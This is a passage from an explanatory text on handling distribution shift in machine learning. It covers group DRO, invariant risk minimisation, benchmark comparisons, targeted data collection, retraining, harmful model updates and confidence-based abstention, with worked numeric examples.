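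This limits how high the error rate can rise when the mix of groups changes. If the model is wrong on 8% of one group and 15% of the other, no mix of the two can produce an error rate above 15%, as long as the cases within each group stay the same. But developers need to know which group each training example belongs to, and the guarantee doesn't cover a group that was missing from the training data. If one group is hard for any model, perhaps because its photographs are blurred, training may reduce accuracy on other groups for little gain. Large networks can also fit every training example, which leaves no worst group to improve. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues point out that group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation, meaning limits on how closely the model fits its training data.

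Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains a model to rely on features that predict equally well in every training environment. Suppose a model must recognise waterbirds in pictures from two parks. The bird's shape gives the right answer 80% of the time in both parks, while the background does so 95% of the time in one and 85% in the other. Ordinary training would favour the background, which is right 90% of the time on average. Invariant risk minimisation penalises using the background, because the probability that a bird pictured against water is a waterbird differs between the parks. If the background is worthless in a third park, the model that uses shape is still right 80% of the time.

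The method depends on training environments that differ in how well features such as the background predict the label. If the background had predicted it correctly 90% of the time in both parks, the background would have looked as reliable as the shape.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested such methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They built a benchmark, DomainBed, from seven image collections, each with several domains, such as photographs and sketches. They trained on all but one domain, tested on the remaining one, and put equal effort into tuning every method. Ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods, none of which beat it by more than about a percentage point on average. Earlier papers had often compared a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one, or had chosen settings using results on the test domain, which a developer can't do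 before release.

Results on WILDS, the collection of real shifts, were similar, with one important exception. Group DRO raised a toxic-comment classifier's accuracy on its worst group from 56% to 70%. The method was designed for cases like this, where the groups are known and present in the training data.

Some later methods have clearly beaten ordinary training on DomainBed. SWAD (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021), which averages a network's parameters over many training steps and doesn't use domain labels, raised average accuracy on five of the collections from 63.3% to 66.9%. Varied pretraining has brought larger gains on everyday photographs. It's harder to say which of the newer methods is best. A 2025 survey by Tamang and colleagues compares the highest scores from each method's own paper without rerunning the methods, so differences in tuning can distort the comparison.

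### Collecting data from the place of use

New labelled data are often the better investment, especially if the team chooses them deliberately. Suppose the camera company can afford to label 1,000 more photographs. The effective sample size for a half-and-half mix depends on where they come from:

| Photographs added | Own cameras | Other brands | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 | 500 | 1,900 |
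| 1,000 in the old proportions | 10,450 | 550 | 2,090 |
| 1,000 from other brands | 9,500 | 1,500 | 5,180 |

The targeted photographs add about 17 times as much as those collected the old way. The wheat model in WILDS also gained far more from pictures of the test regions than robust training methods gained on DomainBed.

New data are also the only general remedy for concept shift, although a missing feature can sometimes explain the difference, as education did for employment in Maryland. If the change is small, a team can train the model on the old and new records together so that it learns how the new place differs, but if the change is large, including the old records may make the model worse.

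Targeted collection works only for groups the team has identified, and a convenient sample can introduce a new selection bias. If the company buys its extra pictures from professional photographers, they will cover more brands but include few blurred holiday snaps. The company should draw the extra pictures at random from real use where it can.

### Retraining

Retraining on recent data is the usual response when the world keeps changing. Zinkevich advises teams to decide how often to retrain by measuring how much quality they lose with a model that is a day, a week or a quarter old. Most advertising systems need daily updates because new advertisements arrive every day. The search model for Google Play could go longer without updates, though the effects could show in under a month.

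The team must also decide how much old data to keep. Suppose flat prices rise by 1% a month, and a city has 100 sales a month whose prices scatter by 20% around the going rate. A simple model predicts next month's price level from the average of recent sales:

| Months of data | Error from old prices | Typical error from chance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
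| 12 | 6.5% | 0.6% | 6.5% |

Two months is the best choice here. In a town with only ten sales a month, four months would be best, because chance matters more. A model that included the trend could make good use of older sales if the trend continued.

Retraining can't correct data that arrive with the same bias every time, such as clicks on results that the system chose to show.

### When an update harms the old population

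An updated model can also get worse on cases that the old one handled well. In an example from *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a team updates hospital A's medical imaging model with data from hospital B's new scanners. The new model may do better at B but worse at A, even if the right answer for any given image is the same at both.

They bound the change in loss at A by going from the old model to the new one in four steps. The losses below are invented:

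| Model | Cases | Average loss | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | All of A's patients | 0.30 | |
| Old | Training sample from A | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| New | Training sample from B | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| New | All of B's patients | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| New | All of A's patients | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The loss at A has risen by 0.10, and it can't have changed by more than the sum of the steps, 0.20. A large change in the last row means the new model is sensitive to the difference between the hospitals' images. The team can estimate an upper limit on the change in that row without new labels from A by multiplying a measure of the distance between the two sets of images by a measure of how quickly the model's loss changes with its input.

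Anjidani and colleagues combined the distance between the old and new images with the disagreement between the old and new models to produce a score that warns of harmful updates. They tested it on 20 candidate replacements for a model trained on photographs, each made by training that model further on sketches. The score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the harm the candidates did on photographs. The new model's average confidence, a much simpler measure, also correlated strongly with harm (−0.87, negative because confidence fell as harm rose). At one threshold for harm, the score separated harmful updates from safe ones with an AUC of 1.00, and confidence did so with 0.98. All 20 candidates came from the same pair of domains, so the score's advantage may not carry over to other updates. The method also covers only covariate shift.

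A team that still has a representative labelled test set from hospital A should run both the old and new models on it. Zinkevich also recommends running both models on the same sample of requests before launch and measuring how much the results differ. Users will notice little change if the results are nearly the same, but if they differ a lot, someone should look at the cases that changed. If the update makes predictions worse for the old population, the team can include more of the old data in training, or keep both models and choose which to use by hospital.

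### Declining uncertain cases

If none of this makes a model accurate enough, it can abstain on uncertain cases and pass them to a person. Developers set a confidence threshold, and the model answers only when its confidence exceeds it. They then track coverage, the share of cases the model answers, and precision, here the share of those answers that are right.

A threshold chosen on old data can fail when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a bank's chatbot sorts messages by what the customer wants. It answers 90% of messages that fit one of its categories and gets 95% of those answers right. It also answers half of the messages that fit no category, and those answers are always wrong. If the share of messages that fit no category rises from 6% to 30%, the chatbot's precision falls from about 92% to about 77%, even though the model and the threshold are the same.

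*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a standard dataset of customer requests, with a target precision of 90%. When 30% of the requests fitted no category, the old thresholds gave 75.3% precision. The researchers then reweighted the old cases to match the new mix and chose new thresholds. With the exact weights, precision rose to 93.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. With weights estimated by a classifier, it answered 68.7% of requests, but precision was 86.7%, below the target.

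Concept shift was harder to repair. The simulation turned some of the model's confident right answers into wrong ones without changing the inputs, so comparing old and new inputs did not reveal the shift. At 5% severity, new labels brought precision back to 91.3%, with 51.7% of requests answered. At 10%, the system declined every request. The test was demanding because a confidence threshold can't remove errors of this kind. Real errors may be easier to spot, though a model that relies on a shortcut can also be confidently wrong.

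The system also declined so many cases because the researchers required statistical proof that each threshold met the target. If the model's true error rate on answered cases is 5%, a team needs 179 of them for an 80% chance of proving that the rate is at most 10%. Proving this for 50 groups at once takes 450 answered cases per group, or 13,407 per group if the true error rate is 9%.

Small groups may therefore get no answers. On another dataset, with 18 kinds of request, such as music or calendar questions, the researchers kept the kinds separate, and the system left on average at least six of them completely unanswered. Overall coverage doesn't show this, so a team should report coverage for each group. It should also account for the burden of handling declined cases, which may be heavy if they go to busy specialists, as the ungradable eye photographs did in Thailand.
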